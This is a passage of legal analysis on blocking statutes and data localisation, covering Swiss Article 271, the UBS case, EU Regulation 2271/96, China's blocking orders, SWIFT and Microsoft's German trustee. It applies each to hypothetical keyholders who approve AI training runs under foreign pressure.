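Article 271 originated in a 1935 kidnapping, when a Gestapo agent lured Berthold Jacob, a German Jew, into a trap and took him to Germany. The Swiss government responded with an emergency decree against foreign agents, and its wording became part of the Criminal Code that took effect in 1942, according to Fischer and Hondius (2022) in *Article 271 (1) of the Swiss Criminal Code*.

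Article 271 makes it a crime to perform acts reserved for a public authority on Swiss territory for a foreign state without permission. Offenders risk up to three years in prison or a monetary penalty, and at least one year in prison in serious cases. The ban applies to private individuals as well as officials, and to anyone who helps them. In 1988 the Federal Supreme Court applied it to a Zurich lawyer who had questioned bank employees for a client facing criminal proceedings in Australia. An American lawyer who flew to Zurich to collect evidence from a keyholder could commit the same offence.

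Swiss law determines which activities belong to a public authority, and these include gathering evidence for a lawsuit. Swiss judges do this themselves, whereas American courts leave it largely to the parties. A foreign court therefore needs Swiss help to question a witness in Geneva by video, although the witness may travel abroad to testify in person.

A Swiss party to a foreign civil lawsuit may hand over its own documents directly if refusing would only damage its case, for instance by leading the court to believe its opponent. If refusing could lead to punishment for contempt, the request generally has to go through the Swiss authorities. If an American judge threatens a Swiss company with daily fines, handing over the documents directly is therefore more likely to be a crime under Article 271.

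Each federal department, or the Federal Chancellery, grants permission within its own field. Fischer and Hondius report that the authorities usually deal with requests for permission quickly. But the Swiss government explained in a brief to an American court in the UBS case that it could authorise only activities that Swiss procedures for assisting foreign states would otherwise cover.

### The asset manager's USB stick

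A ruling by the Swiss Federal Supreme Court (2021) shows how far the article reaches. The chairman of a Zurich asset management company reported the firm to the US Department of Justice in 2012 because some of its clients might have evaded American taxes. The department declined to request their files through official channels. In November 2013 he travelled to the United States, where a lawyer acting for him gave the department a USB stick with 109 client files. He hoped the department would agree not to prosecute the firm.

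The Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, reported the matter to federal prosecutors. A court acquitted the defendant in 2018, but the Supreme Court sent the case back, and in 2019 the lower court fined him 10,000 francs. CDBF's *Transfer of client data to the United States* notes that the first appeal concerned whether he had misunderstood the law, an issue that involved a professor's legal opinion. The lower court convicted him despite that opinion, and the Supreme Court upheld the fine on 1 November 2021.

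The court looked at the nature and purpose of the act, not at who performed it. The files contained private information about clients that the firm was not free to hand over, so the Americans should have obtained them through the Swiss authorities. The chairman did something reserved to those authorities when he delivered the files directly. Copies in another country made no difference, because he had brought the data from Switzerland.

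### Whether Article 271 covers a key

Suppose an engineer in Zurich holds one of the five key shares and an American court orders her to surrender it. A key share doesn't identify anyone, so it falls outside the Swiss court's clearest category of protected information. But the Swiss court also said more broadly that Article 271 applies to information that a person may lawfully release only under an official order. If the engineer's contract forbids her to give the share to anyone without such an order, she could argue that this principle covers it, and the threat of contempt would strengthen her argument.

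Article 273 of the Criminal Code may give the keyholder better grounds to refuse than Article 271. It forbids making a business secret accessible to a foreign official agency and carries the same maximum sentence as Article 271. The data centre would presumably regard its key shares as business secrets.

If she used the share to approve an AI training run, however, her signature would be a private act even if a foreign government had ordered it, because no Swiss authority appears to have the job of approving such runs. Fischer and Hondius suggest that an act lawful in a domestic case should also be lawful in a cross-border one. The answer might change if her approval decrypted stored records for a foreign investigation, because she would then be helping to gather evidence.

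Parliament could bring such approvals within Article 271 without amending it. If a new law required a federal office to approve large training runs, a keyholder who approved one for a foreign state without permission might be usurping the office's role. The other disclosure bans described so far would be harder to extend to the use of a key. However, the new law would also give the Swiss government a formal say over every large run.

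A foreign order to withhold approval is harder to classify. A refusal looks like a private act because keyholders are supposed to be free to say no. But seizing property is a task for public authorities. If a foreign state gave such an order to stop a Swiss laboratory from using its own computers, a keyholder who obeyed might be carrying out a foreign seizure on Swiss soil, though this argument is untested.

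The engineer cannot avoid the ban simply by leaving the country. Most Swiss scholars think the ban applies if part of the offence takes place in Switzerland. If she carried her token from Zurich to New York and surrendered it there, her case would be much like the asset manager's. If she had always kept it in New York, the Swiss connection would be much weaker.

### The first 255 names

The UBS dispute became public on 1 July 2008, when a federal judge in Miami authorised the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to serve a "John Doe" summons on the bank. The IRS uses these summonses to obtain information about taxpayers it can't yet name. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Judge Approves IRS Summons for UBS Swiss Bank Account Records* (2008), a former UBS banker said the bank managed about $20 billion in undeclared American accounts.

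The United States also asked for data under its tax treaty with Switzerland, but the treaty provided for help only in cases of "tax fraud or the like". Swiss law distinguished fraud from ordinary tax evasion, such as leaving income off a tax return.

Meanwhile, American prosecutors were preparing charges against UBS itself. They offered to settle if they received some client data immediately. On 18 February 2009 FINMA ordered UBS to surrender data on 255 customers and passed it to the Americans without waiting for the treaty procedure to finish. FINMA (2009) justified the order on the grounds that criminal charges could destroy the bank and destabilise the Swiss financial system. UBS also agreed to pay $780 million (U.S. Department of Justice, *UBS Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, 2009).

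Some customers went to court in Switzerland, but the judges issued their injunction too late. Swissinfo's *Authority says UBS data handover was “correct”* reports that FINMA replied that it had already sent the documents. FINMA's president acknowledged that the decision had been made under intense American pressure.

### The threat to take control of the data

The Justice Department continued the tax case after the settlement, asking the court in Miami that same month to enforce the summons, which covered about 52,000 accounts. On 30 April the Swiss government filed a brief arguing that compliance would break Articles 271 and 273 as well as the banking secrecy law. The brief listed 29 convictions under Article 271 and 26 under Article 273 since 1984. These totals don't show how many offenders had obeyed a foreign court, but France could point to only one conviction of any kind under its blocking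 statute.

The IRS replied that Swiss courts would excuse UBS for acting under an American order. The Government of Switzerland (2009) answered in its second filing, on 7 July, by citing a Basel case. A man in a German prison had given German authorities protected information about German investors in Switzerland to avoid a longer sentence. The Basel court accepted that the Germans must have put considerable pressure on him, but still upheld his punishment for breaking Article 273 and banking secrecy. A Swiss keyholder arrested abroad could therefore be punished there for refusing to disclose information, and then punished again in Switzerland if they gave in.

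In the second filing, the Swiss government also threatened to take "effective control" of the data at UBS if necessary and expressly forbid the bank to comply. It had done something similar in the 1980s, when it confiscated documents that an American court had ordered Marc Rich, a commodities company, to produce. Although the company had by then given up its right to rely on Swiss law, the American appeals court sent the case back for a hearing on whether Switzerland had the missing documents, because a court should not hold a company in civil contempt if the company cannot obey.

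The government also invoked the act of state doctrine, under which American courts do not question the validity of a foreign government's official acts on its own territory. In 1997 a federal appeals court in California had relied on it to stop a judge from taking control of assets that two Swiss banks held for the estate of Ferdinand Marcos, the former president of the Philippines. Switzerland had frozen the assets. An American judge might therefore have to respect a Swiss seizure, but has wide discretion over how much weight to give a general ban on disclosure.

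Five days after the filing, the American government and UBS asked the judge in Miami to pause the case so they could negotiate, and he never had to rule on the Swiss threat.

If the Swiss government seized the Zurich engineer's token, that could protect her from contempt in the same way. But the government might then be able to approve training runs in her place, unless the data centre could cancel the share or a password only she knew protected it.

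### What the August agreement gave each side

The two governments signed an agreement on 19 August 2009. The United States would submit a new request under the tax treaty, covering about 4,450 of the 52,000 accounts, and Switzerland would process it within a year. In return, the United States would stop trying to enforce the summons and eventually withdraw it.

The percentage exaggerates the Swiss success. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Discloses Terms of Agreement with Swiss Government Regarding UBS* (2009) predicted that the United States would receive "substantially all of the accounts of interest". The United States also kept the right to return to court if the results were much lower than expected. While the agreement was being carried out, other account holders had a reason to come forward because the IRS offered reduced penalties to those who confessed before it obtained their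 names.

Still, the Swiss ban probably improved the terms of the compromise. American officials had to work through the treaty, and account holders received notice and could appeal to Swiss judges. But Switzerland had also announced in March 2009 that it would accept the international standard for sharing tax information and stop limiting that sharing to fraud cases, a limit the United States had long found too narrow. It is hard to tell how much of the compromise came from the threat to seize the data and how much from this change of policy.

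### How the home state removed the obstacles

Swiss judges soon ruled against both transfers. On 5 January 2010 the Federal Administrative Court declared FINMA's order of February 2009 unlawful. According to FINMA's *Comment on the Federal Administrative Court ruling* (2010), the court held that the regulator should have referred the decision to the Federal Council, Switzerland's cabinet.

On 21 January the same court blocked the transfer of an account holder's data under the August agreement. She had not submitted an American tax form, and the court held that failing to act was not alone "tax fraud or the like", even when large sums were involved. The Swiss Federal Administrative Court's *Legal Assistance Proceedings in the Case of UBS* (2010) adds that the governments' agreement could not change the 1996 tax treaty. The ruling was final, though it directly concerned only one of the agreement's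 four categories of account.

The Federal Council responded by revising the agreement with the United States in March 2010 and sending it to parliament, whose approval would give it the same rank as the older treaty. The government warned that only fulfilling the agreement promptly could keep the dispute with the United States from escalating and putting the Swiss economy at risk. Meanwhile, it told the tax authorities to withhold the data of clients who had not consented.

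Parliament approved the agreement on 17 June. The upper house had voted 31 to 9 in favour, and the lower house 81 to 61 with 53 abstentions, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Justice's *Parliament approves UBS Agreement* (2010). Both houses also decided not to let opponents call a referendum. On 15 July the Federal Administrative Court rejected another client's attempt to stop a transfer, now that the agreement had parliament's support.

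Switzerland had supplied about 4,000 cases by mid-November, Swissinfo reported. The IRS withdrew the summons on 15 November 2010.

On 15 July 2011 the Swiss Federal Supreme Court reversed the ruling against FINMA and approved the first transfer as well. The court's *Übergabe von Kundendaten der UBS durch die Finanzmarktaufsicht (FINMA)* (2011) explains that the banking law did not permit the regulator to set aside clients' secrecy, but that in an emergency the authorities can act without a specific law to avert a serious and imminent danger to fundamental interests. FINMA had good reason to fear that charges would bankrupt UBS and gravely damage the economy, and it had acted with the Federal Council's consent.

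The Zurich engineer could not count on Article 271 in a comparable crisis, because the government's emergency power extends beyond banks. If a foreign state threatened to cut Switzerland off from advanced chips or dollar payments, the government could argue that the danger justified handing over her key share. It might also order her to use the share, although that would go further than anything in the UBS case. The danger would have to be serious and imminent, and a judge could review the decision, but the review might come too late. The UBS customers won their first ruling almost a year after their data had left the country.

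A data centre that learned its key shares had been handed over could cancel them and issue new ones, whereas FINMA could not undo the disclosure of 255 customers' names to the US authorities. New shares would not help if someone had already used the old ones to decrypt and copy an AI model.

### How Proton uses the article

Most foreign requests for Swiss data don't lead to a confrontation between governments. Proton, a Swiss company that runs an encrypted email service, routinely deals with such requests. Its *Transparency report* cites Article 271 as the reason it rejects every request sent directly by a foreign authority. Proton obeys valid orders from the Swiss authorities, including those issued to help another country.

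In 2025 Proton received 9,301 orders concerning Proton Mail. It contested 988 and complied with 8,313, or about 89%. These totals don't show how many orders began with a foreign request, but at least one well-known disclosure did. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Proton Mail is not for anonymity* describes how the FBI used a mutual legal assistance treaty to obtain details about an activist in Atlanta from the Swiss justice department.

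Proton's users rely on encryption as well as Swiss law. The company says it cannot decrypt their emails, so an order for their contents would yield nothing readable. Its VPN service, which hides users' internet addresses, keeps no connection logs. According to CyberInsider's *Proton says it rejected all 47 data requests targeting VPN users* (2026), the Swiss authorities had approved all 47 requests reported in July 2026, but Proton had no data that could identify the users.

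The engineer could follow the company's example by refusing direct foreign demands and referring the sender to the Swiss authorities. She could also avoid keeping her own log of approvals, so that neither government could obtain it from her. But she can't avoid keeping the key share, because the data centre needs her to be able to use it.

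## Laws against obeying foreign sanctions: the EU's Regulation 2271/96 and China's first blocking order

Sanctions require a bank to stop making payments or a shipping company to turn away a cargo, so a ban on disclosure doesn't help against them. The EU and China both have laws that forbid people to obey certain foreign sanctions, even when obeying means doing nothing. A foreign order to withhold approval from a training run would work much like a sanction against whoever wanted the run, so these laws could help a keyholder who is being forced to refuse.

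### What the EU regulation forbids

The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 2271/96* (1996) counteracts only the foreign laws listed in its annex, all of which are American and concern Cuba or Iran. The Commission can add others, and an addition takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within two months. After the United States announced on 8 May 2018 that it would restore its sanctions on Iran, the EU took until 7 August to add the relevant laws to the annex. But the EU adds a law only if it chooses to. Al-Haq's *Defending Justice*, a brief by a Palestinian human rights organisation, proposes listing the American sanctions of February 2025 against people who assist the International Criminal Court. Until the EU lists them, a bank in Amsterdam can obey those sanctions without breaching the regulation.

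Article 5 of Regulation 2271/96 forbids compliance with any requirement or prohibition based on a listed law, whether "actively or by deliberate omission". It binds companies incorporated in the EU, EU nationals who live there, and most other people who live or work there. It covers requests from foreign courts, so it can also forbid disclosure if an American court is enforcing a listed law.

Anyone who would suffer serious damage by disobeying the sanctions can ask the Commission for authorisation to comply. The Commission considers, among other things, whether the United States is already investigating the applicant, whether the applicant has an American parent company, and whether the losses could bankrupt the applicant. It may also consider threats to safety and human life. If American sanctions forbade a training run that a keyholder thought dangerous, she could ask to obey them on safety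 grounds. But the regulation sets no deadline for the Commission to answer.

Under Article 4, foreign judgments based on the listed laws have no effect in the EU. Article 6 lets people recover their losses from whoever caused them by applying those laws, if necessary by seizing that party's assets in the EU. The American government would probably claim immunity from such a lawsuit, so the more likely defendants are companies that carried out the sanctions. Article 9 leaves penalties to the member states, and Germany has set a maximum fine of €500,000.

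### SWIFT and the Iranian banks

SWIFT is a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between more than 11,000 banks and other institutions (Swift). It doesn't move the money itself, but a bank that loses access to SWIFT will struggle to make international payments. One of the American laws in the EU's annex forbids providing "specialized financial messaging services", such as SWIFT's, to Iran's central bank and certain other Iranian banks.

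The American government told SWIFT that it expected the company to comply with the restored sanctions and might sanction SWIFT if it did not. On 5 November 2018, the day the sanctions took effect, SWIFT announced that it was suspending some Iranian banks. Reuters' *SWIFT Says Suspending Some Iranian Banks' Access to Messaging System* (2018) notes that the EU had tried to use the regulation to prevent this. SWIFT did not mention the sanctions in its statement and said only that it was protecting the stability and integrity of the global financial system.

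The Commission's spokeswoman called the decision "regrettable" two days later, according to The Algemeiner's *EU Says SWIFT Decision on Iran Banks Regrettable* (2018). Germany's economics ministry told parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages (2018), that it had no influence over SWIFT. Belgium would have decided any penalty, and none appears to be public. SWIFT may have had a defence, since it did not name the banks and the annex covers only some of them. Still, the American threat prevailed even though the EU's law described SWIFT's service almost exactly.

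The EU did not object in principle to cutting off Iranian banks. In March 2012, Swift announced that it would disconnect Iranian banks under European sanctions because an EU decision required it to (Swift 2012). A keyholder's home state might likewise order a refusal one year and forbid the same refusal a few years later, when a foreign government wants it.

### Bank Melli's telephone lines

Eleven days after SWIFT's announcement, Telekom Deutschland cancelled all its telephone and internet contracts with Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank with a branch in Hamburg. The bank had always paid on time and could not do business in Germany without these services. Telekom also cut off at least four other customers with links to Iran. Telekom's parent group made about half of its turnover in the United States.

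A Hamburg court ordered Telekom to keep the lines open until the ordinary notice periods ran out, the last of them in January 2021. Telekom then gave ordinary notice without giving a reason. Bank Melli argued that the only reason was the American sanctions. A higher court in Hamburg referred the dispute to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which had to decide three issues in *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland GmbH* (2021).

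The court first held that Article 5 applied even though no American authority had ordered Telekom to do anything. Sanctions often work through the threat of punishment alone, so a ban that applied only after a specific order would not prevent most of their effect.

The court also held that a company such as Telekom may end a contract with a sanctioned customer without giving a reason. But if all the evidence before the national court suggests at first sight that the company was complying with a listed law, the company must prove that it had another motive. The court shifted the burden of proof because evidence of a company's motives is usually in its own files, where the customer can't see it.

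The last question was what should happen if Telekom failed to prove this. Under German law, a termination that breaches a statutory ban is void, so Telekom would have to keep serving the bank. The court accepted this result unless it would harm Telekom disproportionately. The German judges had to weigh the regulation's aims against how much business Telekom might lose and how likely that loss was. They could also hold it against Telekom that it had apparently never asked the Commission for authorisation.

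*One case in thirty years* (Poll, 2026) reports that the Hamburg court annulled the cancellations in October 2022 and that Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Telekom's challenge in 2023. Telekom lost despite its argument that half of the group's turnover was at risk. A keyholder who feared American sanctions could make the same argument about her livelihood, but she would be wise to apply to the Commission first.

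The German government had been more sympathetic to Telekom than the courts were. In July 2019 it told parliament that companies could consider risks to their American business, provided they stayed within the law. The answer, the Bundestag's *Deutsche Unternehmen im Spannungsfeld zwischen USA und Iran* (2019), also records that the government had not discussed the matter with either company, although the German state was the largest shareholder in Telekom's parent.

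### The single German fine case

Poll, who campaigns in Berlin against the American embargo on Cuba, takes the title *One case in thirty years* from Germany's record of enforcing the regulation. The figure comes from a government answer of March 2015, the Bundestag's *Anwendung der US-amerikanischen Blockadegesetze gegen Kuba in der Europäischen Union* (2015). Customs offices, which handle these offences, had opened one case that could lead to a fine since 2009. The Karlsruhe office opened it in 2012 and later dropped it without a fine. The government could not count earlier cases because the offices no longer had the files.

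The official figure therefore covers about six years, not thirty, according to the body of Poll's article. Poll also quotes the economics ministry as telling parliament in January 2019 that it had imposed no penalties so far, and reports that no official figures exist for the years since. Germany may have punished someone before 2009 or after January 2019, but there is no sign of it.

The 2015 answer also suggests why so little happened. In 2011 German officials told the Commission about a company's complaint and similar problems other companies had with PayPal's European business. A senior German diplomat raised PayPal's conduct with the Commission's head of trade in January 2012 and heard nothing more. The Commission later wrote to a member of the German parliament that it had received no reports from German authorities. The German government could not explain this. It said it was the Commission's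 job to examine possible breaches, even though the regulation leaves penalties to member states.

Few companies report being affected. The regulation requires anyone whose interests are affected by the listed laws to tell the Commission within 30 days, but Poll counts only 63 reports from the whole EU between August 2018 and March 2021. In January 2026 the German government still had no figures on how many companies in Germany had been affected by American sanctions (the Bundestag's *Durchsetzung der US-Blockade gegen Kuba im Rechtsraum der Europäischen Union*, 2026).

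In 2020 the Commission authorised Clearstream, a securities depository near Frankfurt, to follow American sanctions in a particular case. Poll reports that the EU's General Court upheld the decision.

### China's order on the five refineries

China's Ministry of Commerce issued its Blocking Rules in January 2021 but made no order under them for more than five years. The rules apply when a foreign measure stops Chinese companies from trading normally with a third country. Between March 2025 and April 2026, the United States put five Chinese refineries on its sanctions list for allegedly buying Iranian oil. Xie, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *从制度到实践* that such a listing may expose companies with no American connection to "secondary" sanctions, which are penalties for dealing with a listed company.

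The ministry's order of 2 May 2026 forbids Chinese citizens and organisations to recognise, enforce or comply with the US sanctions on the five refineries, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China's Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026) adds that anyone who disobeys risks a warning, an order to correct their conduct, or a fine whose amount the rules do not specify. A bank in Shanghai may therefore be punished in China if it freezes a refinery's account to comply with the sanctions, or lose its access to dollars if it keeps the account open.

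The order still leaves some room to stop doing business with the refineries. Zhao and Tong (2026), in *Ministry of Commerce Issues Blocking Order Against U.S. SDN Sanctions*, advise that a company may normally end a deal that the sanctions have made impossible to perform, but must not refuse one it could still carry out. On that reading, a trader whose dollar payment is stuck in New York would probably be safe, but a bank that could have made the payment in yuan would not.

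Morrison Foerster records no penalty for breaking the order, and it is unclear whether banks and traders changed how they treated the refineries. President Trump said after visiting China in May that he was considering lifting the sanctions on the refineries. In late June a Chinese trade bulletin, the Shenzhen Commerce Development Promotion Centre's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), listed a temporary lifting of American sanctions on Iranian oil. Because this covered Iranian oil in general, it probably had more to do with Iran than with the five refineries, though the Chinese order may have contributed.

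### Private lawsuits in China

Chinese companies have not waited for the ministry to issue a blocking order. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 lets them sue anyone who harms them by carrying out discriminatory foreign measures, even without one.

In June 2026 China's Supreme People's Court published a judgment of this kind by the Shanghai Maritime Court. Morrison Foerster's *China's Court Takes Expansive View in Applying the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law* (2026) describes the dispute. In October 2022 a Hong Kong subsidiary of Hikvision, a Chinese maker of surveillance cameras, hired the Singapore carrier Ocean Network Express to ship equipment to Panama. Hikvision itself was on an American export control list. When the cargo arrived, the carrier asked who the end users were. The subsidiary disclosed only that some of it was going to Venezuela and Nicaragua, so the carrier sent everything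 back to Shanghai.

The contract specified Singapore law and allowed the carrier to return cargo that posed risks. The court held that the Chinese law overrode that choice, and that complying with American export controls did not excuse the carrier. It awarded the full value of the shipment plus interest. The American list restricts supplies to Hikvision, not sales by it, so the carrier may have gone further than American law required. A company under a clearer American order might have had a more sympathetic case, but the court's reasoning would not have helped it.

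Two more lawsuits are pending against the Chinese subsidiaries of American banks. In July 2023 Haiyue, a state-controlled energy company, sent about $40 million to an oil trader in Hong Kong through two banks in the United States, but the money never arrived. The United States put the trader on its sanctions list in February 2024, and the banks later told Haiyue that they had frozen the money or released it to the American authorities. Haiyue sued in Beijing and Shanghai in February and March 2026, before the ministry's first blocking order. Haiyue is using the banks' business in China to reach their conduct abroad, much as the Florida court used the Bank of Nova Scotia's Miami branch.

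Claimants can also seek court orders as well as money. In May 2026 the Chinese company Wingtech sued its Dutch subsidiary, the chipmaker Nexperia, in a Chinese court over measures that the Dutch authorities had taken. Wingtech wants about $1.2 billion and an order requiring the defendants to help end those measures. If Wingtech wins, people in the Netherlands could owe damages in China for obeying the Dutch government.

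### Who enforces the bans

In the EU, the Commission chooses which foreign laws to list, and everyone the regulation covers is then banned from obeying them. National authorities are responsible for punishing breaches, but Germany's have done almost nothing. The regulation's clearest success came about because Bank Melli spent more than four years suing Telekom.

In China, the Ministry of Commerce decides which measures to block and can itself punish those who disobey. The ministry took more than five years to issue its first order, whereas Hikvision's subsidiary refused the cargo and sued about four months after the carrier sent it back. Private lawsuits may also serve the government's purposes, since Haiyue is state-controlled and the Supreme People's Court chose to publicise the Hikvision judgment.

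In both systems, the customer harmed by the foreign sanctions is the person most likely to enforce the ban on obeying them. For a keyholder, that would be the developer whose training run she refused to approve. The law would give her a reason to disobey the foreign state, but it would also let the developer sue her if she obeyed.

Requiring approval from three of five keyholders would complicate such a lawsuit, because one refusal does no harm when three others agree. If three refuse, the developer might have to show why each one refused.

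### Orders to withhold or use a key

Suppose a university in Havana pays a data centre in Tallinn for a training run, and American officials warn the keyholders that approving it would violate the embargo on Cuba. The embargo is listed in the annex to Regulation 2271/96, and Article 5 prohibits complying with listed laws, including by deliberate omission. The engineer who holds a key in Tallinn therefore could not lawfully withhold her approval because of the warning.

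She could still refuse because she thought the model was dangerous. But if she refused just after the warning, she might have to prove that safety was her real reason. Under this regulation, a log of concerns she had written down before the warning could be her best evidence, although Proton's example suggested that a keyholder should keep no log for a government to demand.

If the engineer lost, she could face more than damages. The Hamburg court ordered Telekom to keep performing its contracts, and an Estonian court might similarly order her to sign if her contract obliged her to. Her home state would then be using a law against forced refusal to force her to approve. A keyholder who promises to consider each run, but does not promise to approve any, would be harder to compel.

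Article 5 would rarely help against a foreign order to use a key. It covers foreign requirements as well as prohibitions, but the listed laws mostly forbid dealings with Cuba and Iran. It would not cover an American order under a new AI law to stop a French laboratory's training run unless the Commission first added that law to the annex. Adding the Iran sanctions took about three months, and a developer might not be able to wait that long. The regulation protects people engaged in international trade, so an unpaid keyholder with no commercial role might fall outside it.

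China's order of May 2026 is even narrower because it covers only five refineries. If one of them wanted to train a model, the engineer in Shenzhen could not refuse merely because the refinery was under American sanctions. The ministry would have to issue a new order to apply the same rule to any other customer.

The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law applies more broadly. If the United States told keyholders to block a Shanghai laboratory's training runs and a professor in Singapore obeyed, the laboratory could sue the professor in China. After the Hikvision judgment, a clause choosing Singapore law might not protect the professor. An agreement to arbitrate disputes in Singapore might not help either, since a court in Nanjing disregarded one in a similar case in 2024. But the laboratory would have trouble collecting damages if the professor had no property in China.

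The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law is poorly suited to countering a foreign order to approve a run, because such an order does not restrict a Chinese company's business the way sanctions do. The Chinese government would more likely use Decree 835, which covers foreign measures of every kind.

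## Keys and data deliberately placed abroad: SWIFT, Microsoft's German trustee and sovereign clouds

The laws described so far forbid people to obey a foreign order but leave them able to do so. Some companies have tried to get out of a foreign state's reach in advance, by storing data in another country or letting someone else control access to it. A few have tried to make themselves unable to obey. American judges may hold a self-made obstacle against a company, but they cannot get data from someone who has no way to access it.

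### SWIFT's move to Europe

SWIFT, the banks' messaging cooperative, used to keep every payment message on two identical servers, one in Europe and one in the United States. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury began serving subpoenas on SWIFT's American arm for messages that might help trace terrorists' money. The Treasury didn't need anyone's consent in Europe, because even messages about payments within Europe, such as from Madrid to Milan, were already copied to the American server.

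In 2007, after talks with the EU, the Treasury promised to use European data only against terrorism, to search the data only where the Treasury already had evidence of a link to terrorism, and to delete it after a certain period. The French judge Jean-Louis Bruguière checked for the EU and reported in December 2008 that the Treasury was keeping its promises. But the promises were unilateral, and the EU had no veto.

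That changed on 1 January 2010, when SWIFT began keeping European messages in Europe. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the signature of the Agreement* (2010), the Treasury lost access to a significant volume of the messages it had received before. The EU and the United States had signed an interim agreement to prevent this, but the European Parliament rejected it that February, before any data moved under it. The Treasury could not get the European messages for its programme until a second agreement took effect on 1 August.

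SWIFT could have retrieved the messages throughout those seven months, and it still had its American arm. A US court might have ordered that arm to produce them, as the Florida court did with the Bank of Nova Scotia's Miami branch, but nobody appears to have sought such an order. The move seems to have worked because it turned a routine subpoena into a diplomatic question, which both sides preferred to settle by treaty.

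### The conditions of the 2010 agreement

The agreement, which is attached to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 13 July 2010 on the conclusion of the Agreement* (2010), restored the Treasury's access in four steps:

1. The Treasury serves a request on SWIFT under American law and sends a copy to Europol, the EU's police agency.
2. Europol checks that the request identifies the data clearly, shows why the Treasury needs it, is as narrow as possible, and leaves out data on the Single Euro Payments Area, the EU's scheme for transfers in euros.
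3. If Europol confirms this, the request becomes binding in the EU as well as in the United States, and SWIFT sends the data.
4. The Treasury may search the data only for people or organisations that existing evidence links to terrorism. Independent overseers, including one appointed by the Commission, can block any search that breaks the rules.

The Treasury must delete messages it has not extracted within five years. Either side can suspend the agreement immediately if the other breaches it, or end it with six months' notice.

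The agreement gave the EU a say over each request but removed SWIFT's European grounds for refusing. Once Europol has approved a request, SWIFT is "authorised and required" to comply, and the agreement treats it as having met all its duties under European law on the transfer. If SWIFT objects to a request, the agreement offers it only the remedies available in American law. A keyholder who moved her share from New York to Brussels could be in the same position. The United States would need Europe's consent, but Europe might give it and then require her to cooperate.

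Officials from both sides review the arrangement regularly. The European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022) covers the three years to November 2021, when Europol received 33 requests. Europol took two days on average to check each request and never needed more information to do so. Treasury analysts ran 29,807 searches. The overseers checked them all, queried 697 and blocked 114, or about 0.4%, because the search terms were too broad. The Treasury told the reviewers that since 2010 the American government had issued no other subpoenas to SWIFT for data stored in the EU.

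The low number of blocked searches could mean that the analysts were careful or that the overseers were lenient. Europol also has an interest in approving requests, since almost half of the leads from all the searches go to it. The European Commission stressed that Europol's work with American investigators must stay separate from its checks on their requests. If a government body had to approve foreign demands for key shares, one that gained nothing from approving them would be safer.

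### How Microsoft's German trustee worked

Microsoft went further than SWIFT by giving up the ability to open customer data alone. In November 2015 it announced cloud services from two German data centres that it would build and operate. Deutsche Telekom (2015) announced that its corporate customer unit, T-Systems, would control access to the data as "data trustee".

Microsoft explained the procedure to customers. If a hospital in Hamburg reported that its mailboxes had stopped working, it would go roughly as follows:

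1. A Microsoft engineer, who had no access by default, asked T-Systems for it and gave a reason, the part of the system concerned and the time needed.
2. If T-Systems agreed, it gave the engineer a temporary role that covered only that part.
3. T-Systems watched the engineer work, and the system kept a log in a place that Microsoft could not reach.
4. The access ended automatically when the time ran out.

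T-Systems also had to approve and escort any visit to the buildings. The machines in a cloud use digital certificates to recognise each other. An outside company had to approve each certificate, because Microsoft might otherwise have issued one itself and used it to get at the data. Customer data travelled between the two sites on a dedicated German line. Only a small index matching customers' domain names to the German sites was copied to Microsoft's data centres elsewhere.

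If an American court had ordered Microsoft to produce the hospital's emails, Microsoft could have asked T-Systems for access but could not have granted it to itself. It could therefore have argued that it did not have possession, custody or control of the emails, which the CLOUD Act requires before a provider must disclose data. Forrester's *Microsoft and T-Systems Find Innovative Solution To Address Customer Data Privacy Concerns* said that Microsoft could not have complied even if it wanted to. Directions on Microsoft (2015), another analyst firm, was more cautious, calling the model untested in American and European courts. It seems to have stayed untested, since no foreign order for the trustee's data has become public.

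### The weak points of the trusteeship and why it ended

Microsoft still wrote the software. Nextcloud, which sells a competing product, points out in *Microsoft and Telekom no longer offer cloud storage under German jurisdiction* that a foreign government might have compelled Microsoft to add a back door. T-Systems decided who could log in, but that would not have stopped software that Microsoft had secretly altered to send data out. To prevent this, T-Systems would have had to inspect every update and understand what it did.

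T-Systems was also a weak point, because it could open the data. German law would have given it, as trustee, legal grounds to refuse an American demand, but nothing technical would have stopped it from complying. It belonged to the same group as the company that cut off Bank Melli's telephone lines without an American order. A government that could not get the hospital's emails from Microsoft might therefore have got them by threatening Telekom's American business. A data centre that appoints a company as keyholder should consider the whole group's foreign business as well as the address of the subsidiary that holds the share.

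Microsoft stopped accepting new customers for the German cloud in August 2018 and set its closure for 29 October 2021. Microsoft's *Welcome to Azure Germany* attributes this to customers' changing needs. Microsoft instead offered ordinary data centre regions in Berlin and Frankfurt, which keep customers' data in Germany but are fully connected to its global network and have no trustee. But Nextcloud cites a report in the newspaper Handelsblatt, whose sources said that the trustee service was overpriced and unpopular and had lost Microsoft more than €100 million.

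Customers, rather than courts, seem to have ended the experiment. Keeping Microsoft out was expensive and cut customers off from parts of its global service. A data centre that needs approval from people in several countries will also have extra costs and delays, and its customers may leave for a competitor unless a law or treaty requires every large data centre to get the same kind of approval.

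### SecNumCloud's rules on ownership and access

France's SecNumCloud certification requires similar precautions of cloud providers. *Prestataires de services d’informatique en nuage (SecNumCloud)* (2022), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, sets out the requirements and has a chapter on protection from non-European law.

Some of the rules limit foreign states' authority over the provider. The provider must have its headquarters in the EU. Companies from outside the EU may each hold no more than 24% of its shares or voting rights, and no more than 39% together. They may not have a veto or choose most of the board. The provider must store and process customers' data in the EU and administer the service from there.

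Under other rules, a non-European company that supplies a service to the provider must have no technical means of obtaining customers' data or technical records such as logs and administrators' identities. Unless the supplier is itself certified, the provider must also be able to keep its cloud running if the supplier withdraws, either with its own staff's skills or by turning to at least two other companies.

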